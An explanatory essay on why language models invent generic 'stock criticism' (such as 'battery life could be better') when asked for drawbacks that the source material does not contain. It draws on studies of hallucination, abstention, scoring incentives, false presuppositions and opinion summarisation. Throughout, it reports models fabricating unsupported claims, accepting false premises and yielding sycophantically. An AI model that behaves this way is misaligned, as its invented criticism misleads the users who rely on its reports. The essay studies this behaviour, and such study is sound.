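# Why language models invent stock criticism when the source contains none

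## What stock criticism is and how to recognise it

Stock criticism applies a genre's usual complaints to a particular thing without support in the material at hand. People write it, and so do language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The models tend to do so when someone asks for a product's drawbacks, a paper's weaknesses or a plan's risks and the material contains none. In *Hallucinated scepticism*, the lawyer Yule Guttenbeil (2026) describes asking chatbots to attack carefully built documents and getting back "weaknesses" that the documents had already dealt with. Some were points the chatbot had just praised, reworded as flaws. This is one practitioner's experience, reported without counts, but many users will recognise it.

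Take a constructed example. A shopper pastes twenty reviews of a pair of wireless headphones into a chatbot and asks for the pros and cons. All twenty reviews are favourable and none mentions a fault. Under "cons", the model might write any of these:

- "The reviews mention no drawbacks."
- "Battery life could be better."
- "May not suit everyone."
- "Users complain that the headband pinches."

(The headband answer needs a small change to the example: suppose that one of the twenty reviewers did write that the headband pinched after an hour.)

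For the original twenty reviews, "no drawbacks" is the right answer. The battery remark is stock criticism because it is an invented fault that often appears in headphone reviews but is absent from these. "May not suit everyone" is true of nearly every product, so it doesn't help the shopper choose. The headband complaint is real, but the plural makes one reviewer's complaint look like a pattern. *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization* (Malon, 2023) proposed a measure that would catch this distortion by counting the reviews that agree with each statement in a summary and giving no credit for trivial statements. Only one of the twenty reviews would count in support of the headband complaint.

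A source can support a criticism that it never states as one. Suppose three reviewers write that they like still hearing the traffic when they cycle. Their reviews support the criticism that the product blocks little outside noise, although none of them called this a drawback. Such a criticism is easy to mistake for invention, so any test for stock criticism has to allow for it.

### How a model comes to write a drawback

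A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It takes all the text so far (the reviews, the shopper's request and any of the answer it has already written), computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Once the text contains the heading "Cons" and a bullet point, the next token is likely to begin a drawback, because drawbacks usually follow such a heading.

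Those probabilities come from training. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains that during pretraining, a model learns to predict how a document, such as a news article or a forum conversation, continues from its opening part. Post-training then changes how the resulting assistant responds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they give positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones, in the form of a number called the reward. For mathematics or code, developers can often base the reward on whether the answer is correct. A list of cons can't be checked against a correct answer, so its reward will usually depend on whether it looks like a good list to a human or machine judge.

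The source, or context, is the text, image or data that the model receives for the task, which here means the twenty reviews. The prior is the content that the model treats as likely in a given kind of text before it takes the source into account. For a list of headphone cons, the prior probably includes short battery life, a tight fit and a high price. An evidence gap is a point on which the request requires content that the source lacks. The shopper's request creates one by accident. Usman (2026) created such gaps deliberately in *PhantomFill*, for instance with a support ticket for a call that nobody had transcribed.

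*Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) shows a model's prior almost in isolation. The experiments used a small model that chooses among fixed answers, not a chatbot, and gave it documents with the evidence removed. On a sentiment question with three options, the model chose the same option for 90.7% of these documents. It was right 25% of the time, while always choosing the most common correct option would have scored 41.7%. Versions of the model with different fine-tuning had different default answers. A prior can therefore be a default left over from training rather than a good estimate of how often something is true, and a stock criticism such as "battery life could be better" may come from such a default.

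A model's prior can also override relevant content in the source. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites earlier work in which models had to judge whether a conclusion followed from a premise. The models sometimes relied instead on whether the conclusion appeared in their training data.

The wording of the request also matters. "List the drawbacks" presupposes that there are drawbacks. A request can avoid this by saying that there may be none. The prompt in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, asked for at most five criticisms and allowed the model to give none if the paper had no significant issues.

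An answer that takes up that offer is close to what researchers call abstention. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) defines abstention as holding back a definitive answer when a query cannot be reliably resolved, and notes that models still do poorly at it in recent large evaluations. A narrower sense is useful for stock criticism, where abstaining means stating that the source contains nothing on the point. A model can abstain on part of an answer, for example by listing the headphones' pros in full and abstaining only on the cons, or on the whole answer. It doesn't have to use the words "I don't know". Under the grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions that models should decline to answer directly, a response that points out a problem with the question is also accepted, but one that answers the question as written with no caveat is not.

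Over-abstention is reporting no criticism when the source contains some. For example, a model might write "the reviews mention no drawbacks" when one reviewer complained about the headband. False rejection is a related error in tasks with a right answer, where a model judges correct work, such as a valid proof, to be faulty.

### Unsupported is not the same as false

Suppose the shopper buys the headphones and the battery dies after four hours. The invented drawback was true, but it was still unfaithful because nothing in the twenty reviews supported it. An output is faithful if it agrees with its source and factual if it agrees with the world. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) gives unsupported details in a summary as an example of a faithfulness failure. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) even counts some entirely correct answers as hallucinations, because the model reached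 them by flawed reasoning or without a proper basis in its training data.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the distinction into symbols. Write R for the reference text and c for any single claim in an answer. R ⊨ c means that the text gives enough evidence for the claim, and R ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts the claim. Each criterion then flags an answer under its own condition:

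- Faithfulness: the answer contains some c for which R ⊨ c does not hold.
- Factual correctness: the answer contains some c for which R ⊨ ¬c holds, or which is a specific factual claim and untrue.

The source neither supports nor contradicts stock criticism. The twenty reviews do not support "battery life could be better", so the claim fails the faithfulness criterion. If no reviewer discusses the battery, the reviews do not contradict the claim either. It is also not what Valjakka and colleagues mean by a specific claim, such as a date, a name or a number. It therefore passes the factual criterion however long the battery lasts, and fact-checking will miss a good deal of stock criticism for the same reason. The factual criterion's designers meant it for general-knowledge questions, where a true addition does no harm, and they accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries.

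The word "hallucination" covers both kinds of failure, but its definition varies. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use it to mean plausible falsehoods, but note that others use it to mean output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the lack of agreed definitions as an obstacle to comparing results. "Falsehood" is too narrow for stock criticism, which is often too vague to be false. A better definition is content stated as fact that neither the source nor reliable knowledge supports.

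### Moving the criticism to another product

The substitution test applies a criticism to another item of the same kind. If the criticism fits equally well, it probably has little to do with the original item. For example, "Battery life could be better" fits almost any wireless headphones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) applies the test by inspection to a model's complaint about a machine-learning paper and concludes that the complaint would fit essentially any other submission.

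Software can also test whether a sentence is generic. *Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5* (2022) measures how strongly the summaries of other products or services imply the sentence, because a generic sentence will find support almost anywhere. A faithfulness check cannot detect generic sentences, as Hosking, Tang and Lapata (2024) showed in *Hierarchical Indexing for Retrieval-Augmented Opinion Summarization*. They used "The hotel was a building" as the summary of every hotel in a collection of reviews, and an automatic measure of support gave it 99.9%. "The rooms are clean and comfortable" scored 72% on Malon's measure, which is supposed to discount trivial statements. "May not suit everyone" could pass in the same way.

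Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, ran a large version of the test on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. On papers from Nature-family journals, 30.85% of GPT-4's comments matched those of an individual human reviewer. When the researchers shuffled the feedback among papers from the same journal and category, the overlap fell to 0.43%. For papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, it fell from 39.23% to 3.91%.

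This rules out the idea that GPT-4 produced only generic feedback, but some of its feedback could still have been generic. In any one comparison, most comments matched no human comment before the shuffle, so they could not lower the figure afterwards. The same study found that GPT-4 was 2.19 times as likely as human reviewers to ask for experiments on more datasets. Such a request can look specific because it mentions the paper's own datasets by name, even when the model makes much the same request of many papers.

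The substitution test measures how general a criticism is, not whether the source contains it. "The left hinge creaks" passes because it fits few other headphones, even if the model made it up. "Battery life could be better" fails even if it accurately reports a complaint made by half the reviewers.

### Taking the source away

The removal test is to repeat the request without the source. If the model still lists battery life as a drawback when it has no reviews, the remark did not come from the reviews.

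Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?*, asked GPT-4o whether a paper on anonymity in decentralised computing had a strong research background and addressed an important question. They varied how much of the paper the model could see. When it saw only the title, it described a different paper from the same batch, about recognising named entities in Chinese text. Its answers were essentially the same whether it saw the abstract, the abstract and introduction, or the full paper.

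The verdict was favourable in every condition, including the one where the model described the wrong paper. Removing the text changed the reasons but not the verdict, which is a good argument for applying the test to each claim rather than to the whole answer. This is only one example, though, and not a clean one, because the model still had access to the other papers in the batch and the system's prompt told it not to reply "I don't know".

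A criticism may be supported by the source even if the model still writes it when the source is removed. If reviewers do complain about the battery, the model's prior matches the source, and the model may write the same sentence with or without the reviews. A change in the output is also hard to interpret. *MM-SCALE* (2026), a study of moral judgements about images and text, replaced images with a grey patch and text with a placeholder. It treats the results only as a check on sensitivity to the input, because the model may be reacting to how unusual the replacements are. Chatbot output also varies from one run to the next, so a single comparison is weak evidence.

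The source can even prompt the model to invent a criticism. Suppose several reviewers praise the headphones for long flights, and the model adds that they are "bulky to pack". The model might well not have said this without the reviews, but none of them supports it.

Neither test replaces checking whether the source supports the criticism. Guttenbeil recommends making the model quote the passage it is criticising, which works well when the criticism is about something the text contains, but less well when it is about an omission. If a paper includes no test of its method on real data, there is no passage to quote, and someone has to read the whole paper to confirm that the test is missing.

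### Harshness and sycophancy

Stock criticism isn't always harsh. A model can invent a battery problem and still give the headphones four and a half stars. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in AI reviewers, which reused generic questions while scoring papers higher than human reviewers did. Asking a model to be kinder might raise the score without removing the invented fault.

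Stock criticism also differs from sycophancy, which Usman describes as yielding to a user's framing against the evidence. People usually associate sycophancy with flattery, such as praise for a user's cherished plan, whereas the shopper gets an unearned complaint. Even so, the two may share a cause. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) partly attributes hallucination to post-training, which favours answers people reward, and to human raters' preference for answers that agree with them. A request for cons frames the headphones as having some. A model that accepts this framing satisfies the request, and its guess about the battery has some chance of being right, while an empty list may look like a failure to answer.

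Because of this overlap, it is unreliable to test a criticism by pushing back to see whether the model drops it, though this is a popular check. Guttenbeil reports that a chatbot drops its fabricated criticisms after three to five rounds of pushback, and takes this as the point where it begins to engage with the text. That may be so, but a sycophantic model would also drop a sound criticism under the same pressure, so a retraction alone doesn't show that the criticism was invented.

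## Theory: why a guess can beat an admission that nothing is there

An invented battery complaint doesn't help a shopper, but the way developers train and prompt a model can still favour it. The complaint may be the most likely text to come next, it may score better than an empty list, or the request may seem to require it. Each explanation has a gap, and some of the gaps matter especially for criticism.

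### Prediction, and what silence is worth

When the source adds no information, a model trained to predict text does best to fall back on the prior, just as a forecaster with no weather data does best to quote how often it usually rains. This is fine for headphones with no reviews, but if twenty reviews never mention the battery, that is evidence that reviewers had no common complaint about it.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose that 20% of headphones have a battery fault, that each reviewer of a faulty pair mentions the fault with probability 0.15, and that nobody reports a fault that isn't there. Then:

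- If the fault is real, all twenty reviewers stay silent with probability 0.85^20 ≈ 0.039.
- If there is no fault, they stay silent with probability 1.
- Given the silence, the chance of a fault is (0.2 × 0.039) / (0.2 × 0.039 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.0096.

The reviews therefore lower the chance of a battery fault from 20% to about 1%, but a model that treats the lack of any mention of a fault as uninformative still estimates it at 20%.

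The calculation assumes that the reviewers write independently. If they all wrote on the day of delivery, or read each other's reviews first, twenty reviews might carry only as much information as five, and the chance of a fault would be about 10%. If only 2% of reviewers would mention a weak battery, the chance would be 14%. If the seller had deleted every complaint, the lack of complaints would not be evidence, and the chance would be 20%. The text given to a model usually doesn't show which of these situations applies, so some distrust of silence is reasonable. That distrust justifies writing "the reviews don't discuss the battery", but not reporting a complaint.

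Even a model whose estimate stays at 20% has no good reason to report a battery fault, since by that estimate the battery is probably fine. Suppose there are six common faults, each with an independent 20% chance of being real. The chance that at least one is real is then 1 − 0.8^6, or 74%. Before reading any reviews, it is therefore reasonable to guess that the headphones have some drawback, but not to guess any particular one. The prior explains why the model picks the battery over the colour of the cable, but something else must cause it to pick a fault at all.

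Formal work on prediction and hallucination helps less here than one might expect. Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that models that predict text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. Kalai and colleagues later generalised the result, proving that a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would confuse valid statements with invalid ones. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, this implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

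Unlike birthdays, battery complaints recur constantly, and the theory predicts few errors on recurring patterns such as grammar. But there is no pattern to which particular headphones have the fault. The theory therefore fits an invented detail ("dies after four hours") better than the stock phrase, which is often too vague to count as false. The theory also describes models before post-training, and it does not imply that a good predictor must ignore the source's silence, since a better predictor would use it.

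A model could predict text well by listing cons even when the reviews mention none. People who write lists of pros and cons have often used the product themselves, so their lists contain faults that no review on the same page mentions. A model trained on such pages would learn, correctly, that cons need not come from the reviews. This seems plausible, but it is a conjecture about the training data.

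The prediction argument is easy to test by changing the number of reviews that don't mention the battery. On the figures above, the chance of a battery fault is 20% with no such reviews, 10% with five and 1% with twenty. If models invent battery complaints much less often as these reviews accumulate, they are treating silence as evidence against a fault. The invented faults should also change with the product. A model asked about a kettle should produce complaints about noise or limescale. If its complaints don't match what people usually say about kettles, the prior is the wrong explanation.

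### Scoring, and the price of a wrong answer

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so it beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination survives post-training because developers choose their data, methods and models with such scores in mind. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

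The effect appears in real scores. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5.

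The proposed remedy is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A guess then pays when

p − (1 − p)L > 0, which is the same as p > L / (1 + L).

An examiner who wants the model to guess only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t sets the penalty for a wrong answer, L, to t / (1 − t). The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. The 2025 paper misprints the second penalty as 2, but the 2026 paper has the right figure. A guess with a 20% chance of success breaks even at a penalty of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25 points, so the model should abstain if the penalty is larger.

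A model that correctly interpreted reviews that don't mention the battery would put the chance of a battery complaint being right at 1%, and a penalty of about a hundredth of a point for a wrong guess would deter it. With no penalty, guessing still scores better on average than abstaining, even at 1%. Scoring can therefore explain why a model might complain about a battery it has good reason to think is fine, which the prior cannot explain.

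#### Do models respond to the stakes?

If models weighed expected scores when they answered, a stated penalty would make them more cautious. The evidence is mixed. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, and all four abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, they still guessed so often that they would have scored higher by never answering.

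Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that warning models about penalties for wrong answers had almost no effect. They told 11 frontier models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer on school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and had error rates above 10%. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that training instils a habit of answering that a prompt can't override. They add that training on human preferences can treat abstention as unhelpful, which is the part of their explanation most relevant to requests for a list of cons.

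*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the effects of stakes and wording separately in 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of short factual questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only their answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by less than one percentage point. These models responded to being offered a particular reply and hardly at all to the penalty for an error.

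Scoring may still have shaped the models during training, but this evidence counts against the idea that a model calculates, for each request, whether a guess is worth the risk. A user who writes "you will lose points for invented drawbacks" will probably see little effect.

#### Criticism is rarely right or wrong

The larger difficulty is that the scoring argument is about questions that have answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the argument is strongest for multiple choice, where even a random guess has some chance of being right. In open-ended writing, a guess beats abstaining only if the model has some information to base it on.

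For criticism, the trouble goes deeper. The proof assumes that every question has some correct answer other than an abstention. When the reviews contain no drawbacks, "the reviews mention no drawbacks" is the correct answer. Whether a guess beats it depends entirely on how the grader treats it:

| What the grader does | Score for "the reviews mention no drawbacks" | Expected score for "battery life could be better" |
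|---|---|---|
| Checks against the reviews and accepts an empty list | 1 | 0 |
| Checks against the reviews but gives an empty list no credit | 0 | 0 |
| Checks the actual headphones and gives an empty list no credit | 0 | About 0.01, or 0.2 to a model that ignores silence |

Only the last of these graders rewards the guess, and few graders have access to the headphones. Padding an answer can even lose points. Kalai and colleagues suggest extending their framework to open-ended text by counting any response that contains a falsehood as an error. Suppose a list of pros has a 90% chance of being entirely right. Adding a complaint with an independent 20% chance of being true cuts the chance that the whole response is correct to 18%. If the scoring argument is right, we would expect models graded under that rule to leave the complaint out.

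In practice, the grader usually judges overall quality. WildBench, a benchmark built from real user chats, has a model mark responses out of ten. The model is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair one with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues infer from these instructions that "I don't know" may score below a response containing inventions, but they did not measure how judges mark such answers. If a judge treated an empty list of cons as unhelpful, a response with an invented drawback would score higher even when the judge noticed the invention. A careful judge could also regard "the reviews mention no drawbacks" as exactly the help the shopper asked for.

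So the penalty formula can't be applied to criticism with the same numbers. Here p is the chance that a judge will approve of the complaint, which is probably far above 20% for something as vague as "battery life could be better". The scoring argument may well be stronger for criticism than for trivia, but for criticism it depends on how judges behave rather than on a proof.

Researchers could test this argument by showing judges pairs of answers about the same favourable reviews, one that correctly lists no complaints and one that invents a stock complaint. If judges reliably preferred the empty list, the argument would lose its main support. Researchers could also change the reward during training and see whether models invent fewer complaints, which several groups have tried on related tasks.

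### The request, and what it takes for granted

A request to list weaknesses presupposes that some exist, so a model has to reject that presupposition to reply "there are none."

Published text gives a model few examples of admitting that there is nothing to criticise. A reviewer with no criticism usually leaves out the heading "Cons", so in a published review the heading is a sign that the writer found a fault. When the shopper's request supplies the heading, nobody has found a fault, but the model receives the same text.

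A model that accepts the request's presupposition can lose nearly all of what it learned from the reviews. If the twenty reviewers mention none of the six usual faults, and the earlier probabilities apply to each, then each fault has about a 1% chance of being real, and the chance that at least one is real is about 5.6%. If the model takes the request as proof that at least one is real, the chance of a battery fault rises to 0.0096 / 0.056, or about 17%. That is almost the original 20%, even though the model has used the reviewers' silence correctly.

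#### How often models go along with a false premise

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, varied how strongly a request took a claim for granted. They turned roughly 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into requests at five levels, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with supporting evidence. Models that reason before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% at the strongest level. The researchers also read 240 responses in which two of the models supported a false claim. About 12% of these contained fabricated evidence, almost all of it where the user had asked for writing that backed the claim.

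"List the drawbacks" is closer to those writing requests than to a neutral question, since it specifies what the text must contain. However, the shopper's premise is probably harder to reject than a false health claim, because the model may have learned things in training that conflict with the health claim, while nothing it has learned rules out a weak battery in a new pair of headphones.

Models often fail to object to errors they are able to detect. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, planted errors in mathematics problems and tested 15 models with and without an instruction to check the premises. GPT-4o reported 11.0% of the errors without the instruction and 57.4% with it, while o4-mini reported 4.0% and 74.2%.

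Newer models do better, though not reliably. In *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026), users ask for recommendations that depend on a flawed premise. For example, one wants a book with type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't record type size. This is very close to asking for drawbacks that the reviews don't contain. On average, the 11 models noticed the flaw 51.5% of the time, and GPT-5.5 noticed it 59.6% of the time. Yet GPT-5.5 seriously fabricated facts in only 3.9% of its responses, against 53.7% for the much older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A model can evidently accept a bad premise without making anything up, perhaps by recommending a book and not mentioning its type size. This is harder with a list of cons, because each item has to be a drawback.

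#### Why going along usually pays

Most questions people ask chatbots have true premises. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found false presuppositions in about 13%. At that rate, a method that makes a model more sceptical has to gain nearly seven times as much on each question with a false premise as it loses on each question with a true one to break even. The methods they tested did not achieve this. Those best at catching false premises also tended to reject true ones, and simply answering the question gave the best expected result.

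Checking the premise was the weak step. Without reference passages, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 93 of 100 false presuppositions in questions about cancer, but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. A model that applied the same suspicion to requests for drawbacks would tell shoppers that the reviews contain none when they do. The sample is small, and the rate for requests like the shopper's could be quite different. Most products have some fault, so the premise that drawbacks exist is usually true of the product. The 13% figure doesn't show how often it is true of the text a user pastes in.

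But checking should be easier in the shopper's case, because a model needs medical knowledge to verify a claim about cancer but only has to read twenty reviews to verify that someone complained. If models still invent drawbacks, the difficulty of checking is a poor explanation for it.

#### What a change of wording should do

If the wording of the request causes the invention, changing the wording should change how many drawbacks the model invents, even when the reviews stay the same. "Does any reviewer mention a drawback? If so, list it" should produce fewer inventions than "list the drawbacks", and "list five drawbacks" should produce more. A form with a required field for drawbacks should produce more still. If the model invented drawbacks at the same rate across these wordings, the presupposition argument would be wrong.

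Moon's added line suggests that such wording can matter a great deal, but giving a model the option not to answer doesn't always stop it from guessing. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models had to classify 200 invented species of microbe and could answer "NA" for any they didn't recognise. They still made up a classification in 33.6% of answers, with rates ranging from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. This spread is hard to explain by the request alone, since every model received the same one, or by a simple version of the scoring argument, since the developers of all these models compete on much the same benchmarks.

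### Separating the explanations

All three explanations predict some invented drawbacks, so counting the drawbacks can't show which explanation is right. A more useful experiment would also give the model the same twenty reviews in a separate conversation and ask how likely the headphones are to have a battery fault. An answer near 20% would suggest that the model ignores the lack of battery complaints in the reviews. If the model answered near 1% but still listed the battery under "cons", that would point to scoring or the request as the cause.

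Those two explanations are harder to distinguish. An instruction such as "write 'none' if the reviews contain no drawbacks" removes the presupposition that drawbacks exist, but it also signals that an empty list will count as a good answer. If the model then invented less criticism, either explanation would fit. Distinguishing them requires comparing models that differ only in how their developers rewarded them.

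The stated probability may also have little effect on what the model writes. Moon gave models the probability that their own answer was correct and a threshold, then asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. On a measure where following the rule perfectly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, they averaged 0.037. A model could therefore report a 1% chance of a battery fault and still write a complaint about the battery. This is one reason researchers also look for the prior's influence in a model's internal activity.

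## Summaries checked against their sources

Summaries are a good place to look for invented criticism because anyone can compare a summary with its source. Researchers usually split each summary into separate claims, and people or another model then mark each claim as supported or unsupported by the source. The researchers calculate the fraction of unsupported claims in each summary and average it over many summaries.

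In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) named two kinds of unsupported claim. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents something in the source, and an extrinsic hallucination adds something the source doesn't contain. If the headphone reviewers praise the carrying case and don't mention battery life, "comes without a case" is intrinsic and "battery life could be better" is extrinsic, as stock criticism usually is.

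An average over all claims can hide stock criticism. If a summary lists nine pros that the source supports and adds the invented battery complaint, only 10% of its claims are unsupported, even though everything under "cons" is made up. Researchers have to score the cons separately to see the problem.

A summary scored only on whether the source supports its claims loses no marks for an empty list of cons. A judge of overall quality may instead reward the model for filling that list. But checking support alone would also favour a model that left out real complaints, so researchers often report recall too, the share of the source's relevant points that the summary includes.

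### Cons have less support than pros

Bražinskas, Lapata and Titov (2021), in *Learning Opinion Summarizers by Selecting Informative Reviews*, scored the cons separately. They collected 33,324 product summaries by professional reviewers, each with a short verdict, pros and cons, and paired them with the products' customer reviews on Amazon. They trained a small system called SelSum to write the same three parts from ten customer reviews.

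Paid annotators marked each generated sentence for a sample of 50 products as fully supported, partly supported or unsupported by the reviews. They found no support for 32.4% of the sentences in the cons, compared with 11.8% in the pros and 8.8% in the verdicts. One likely reason is that the reviews contained little criticism to summarise, since the products averaged 4.32 stars out of 5.

One published example closely resembles the shopper's headphones. SelSum summarised ten favourable reviews of a Casio watch. Under "cons", it wrote that some owners found the watch too small and that a few said it lacked the features of other models. No reviewer called it too small, and one described the size as "just right". The closest support for the second complaint came from one reviewer, who conceded that the watch wouldn't show the weather or email but called it fantastic value.

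An invented complaint can replace a real one. In another example, three of the ten reviewers of a set of glass food containers said the rubber seal came away from the lid, although one added that the manufacturer had since fixed it. SelSum's summary left out the seal and instead included a complaint that the containers were on the small side, which could make them difficult to store in the microwave. No reviewer wrote this, and it makes little sense.

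### How training texts can teach the habit

Besides using customer reviews, the professional reviewers researched products online, consulted expert users and tested some products themselves. Their lists of cons could therefore contain faults that no customer had mentioned. SelSum learned from many lists of this kind, and chatbots may have too, though that is only conjecture.

Even when a customer had mentioned the fault, the system often couldn't see it during training. The products had 326 reviews each on average, far too many for the system to read at once. Suppose that 20% of a product's reviewers praise its screen, 3% complain about its hinge, and the professional summary mentions both. Ten reviews chosen at random will include:

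- praise for the screen with probability 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89
- a complaint about the hinge with probability 1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 0.26

In about three-quarters of such cases, the system has to reproduce the hinge complaint from reviews that never mention it. It can't learn to find the complaint in the reviews, so it learns which complaints usually appear in a list of cons.

Bražinskas and colleagues observed this in their error analysis. Customers rarely mention that a product comes in several colours, for example, but professional summaries do. The system therefore learned to predict such phrases from the words it had already written instead of from the reviews. They give the same explanation for errors with phrases such as "a few customers", especially in cons that reflect the views of a few people. Those reviews are hard to find in a large collection, so the system relies on the preceding words.

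The way the researchers prepared the data probably made this worse. They discarded every summary that lacked a verdict, pros or cons, so SelSum was never trained on an example in which the correct list of cons was empty.

The study compared systems trained on different reviews to find out how much the choice of reviews mattered. One was trained on random reviews of each product. SelSum was trained on reviews picked by a selector that could see the professional summary, so they were more likely to contain the summary's points. After training, a second selector chose reviews without seeing any summary. The table gives the share of generated sentences that the markers found unsupported.

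| Reviews used in training | Reviews given afterwards | Verdicts | Pros | Cons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 25.1% | 32.3% | 70.5% |
| Random | Selected | 17.5% | 26.4% | 69.4% |
| Selected | Selected | 8.8% | 11.8% | 32.4% |

Giving the system more relevant reviews after training improved the verdicts and pros but made almost no difference to the cons, because the system had learned to write cons without drawing on the reviews. Using more relevant reviews during training cut unsupported cons from 69% to 32%, even though the last two systems summarised the same selected reviews. Differences of a few points don't mean much in a sample of 50 products, but a drop this large is hard to attribute to chance.

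A similar problem occurs in radiology. Radiologists often compare a scan with the patient's earlier ones and note changes in their reports. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) found that systems trained on such reports referred to earlier scans that did not exist. They addressed this by removing references to earlier scans from the training reports.

SelSum has only 140 million parameters and was trained to summarise using one kind of text, so its error rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. The same mechanism can operate wherever the training texts contain criticism whose basis isn't in the model's input, and much published criticism is probably like that. But chatbots also go through post-training, which could weaken or strengthen the tendency, and these experiments can't show which.

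### Asking about a subject that the documents leave out

No instruction allowed SelSum to leave the cons empty. Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) gave chatbot models that permission in *From Single to Multi*. They used two collections of documents, one of news articles and one of conversations such as medical appointments. GPT-4o had written the documents from lists of facts, so the researchers knew what each one was supposed to contain.

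One test used 250 samples, each modified to request a summary of a subtopic that fitted the theme but wasn't explicitly discussed in the documents. The test was partly motivated by opinion summaries, where someone might ask about a product's reliability when no reviewer mentions it. The prompt told the model to write only "No insights found" if it found nothing relevant.

The five models often wrote a summary anyway. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst, replying correctly to only 20.65% of the conversation samples. Llama 3.1 70B did best, at 71.08% for news. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote a summary in up to 44% of cases.

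This suggests that the request's presupposition is not the whole problem. The prompt stated that there might be nothing to find and supplied the exact words for saying so, but even the best model ignored this more than a quarter of the time. The wide gap between models given the same instructions also points to differences in training.

The models abstained less often as the number of documents grew, and the decline was especially sharp for conversations. Llama 3.1 70B was the least affected, dropping by less than 8%. If the models had treated a subtopic's absence from a document as evidence, more documents without it should have made them more willing to report that it was missing. However, the result doesn't isolate how models treat absence, because a longer input is also harder to search and contains more material on neighbouring subtopics that a model can mistake for an answer.

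Some of the summaries may also have been defensible, since a document can support a point without explicitly discussing it. The subtopics were mostly neutral, such as a company's sales or a patient's symptoms. A model might be more likely to invent a drawback, because drawbacks are so predictable, or less likely, because the invention could do harm.

Belem and colleagues ran all five models, which date from 2024, between July and September of that year. Current models probably do better. GPT-5.5, for instance, rarely fabricated facts in Chen and colleagues' test of recommendation requests. But that was a different task, and GPT-5.5 still missed many of the flawed premises, so current models may still not reliably report an absence.

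### Generic and off-topic claims

In their main experiment, Belem and colleagues asked for summaries of subtopics that the documents did discuss. They report that up to 45% of the content was hallucinated in summaries of news and up to 75% in summaries of conversations. These figures are much less alarming given what the researchers counted as hallucinated.

The researchers compared each bullet point in a summary with the list of facts about the subtopic, not with the documents. GPT-4o mini judged whether the bullet point covered a fact fully, partly or not at all. It then repeated the comparison in the other direction, and the researchers kept the worse of the two labels. A bullet point that matched no fact on the list counted as hallucinated, even if the documents supported it.

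The results also depend on how partial matches are scored. The researchers counted them as correct. Counting them as wrong would have changed the results by less than 5 percentage points for news but by up to about 30 for conversations. To check the judge, the researchers compared its decisions with those of GPT-4o. When both models matched a fact to the same bullet point, they gave the same label 91% of the time. Agreement between two models from the same company is weaker evidence than agreement with people, although the researchers also annotated 100 pairs by hand.

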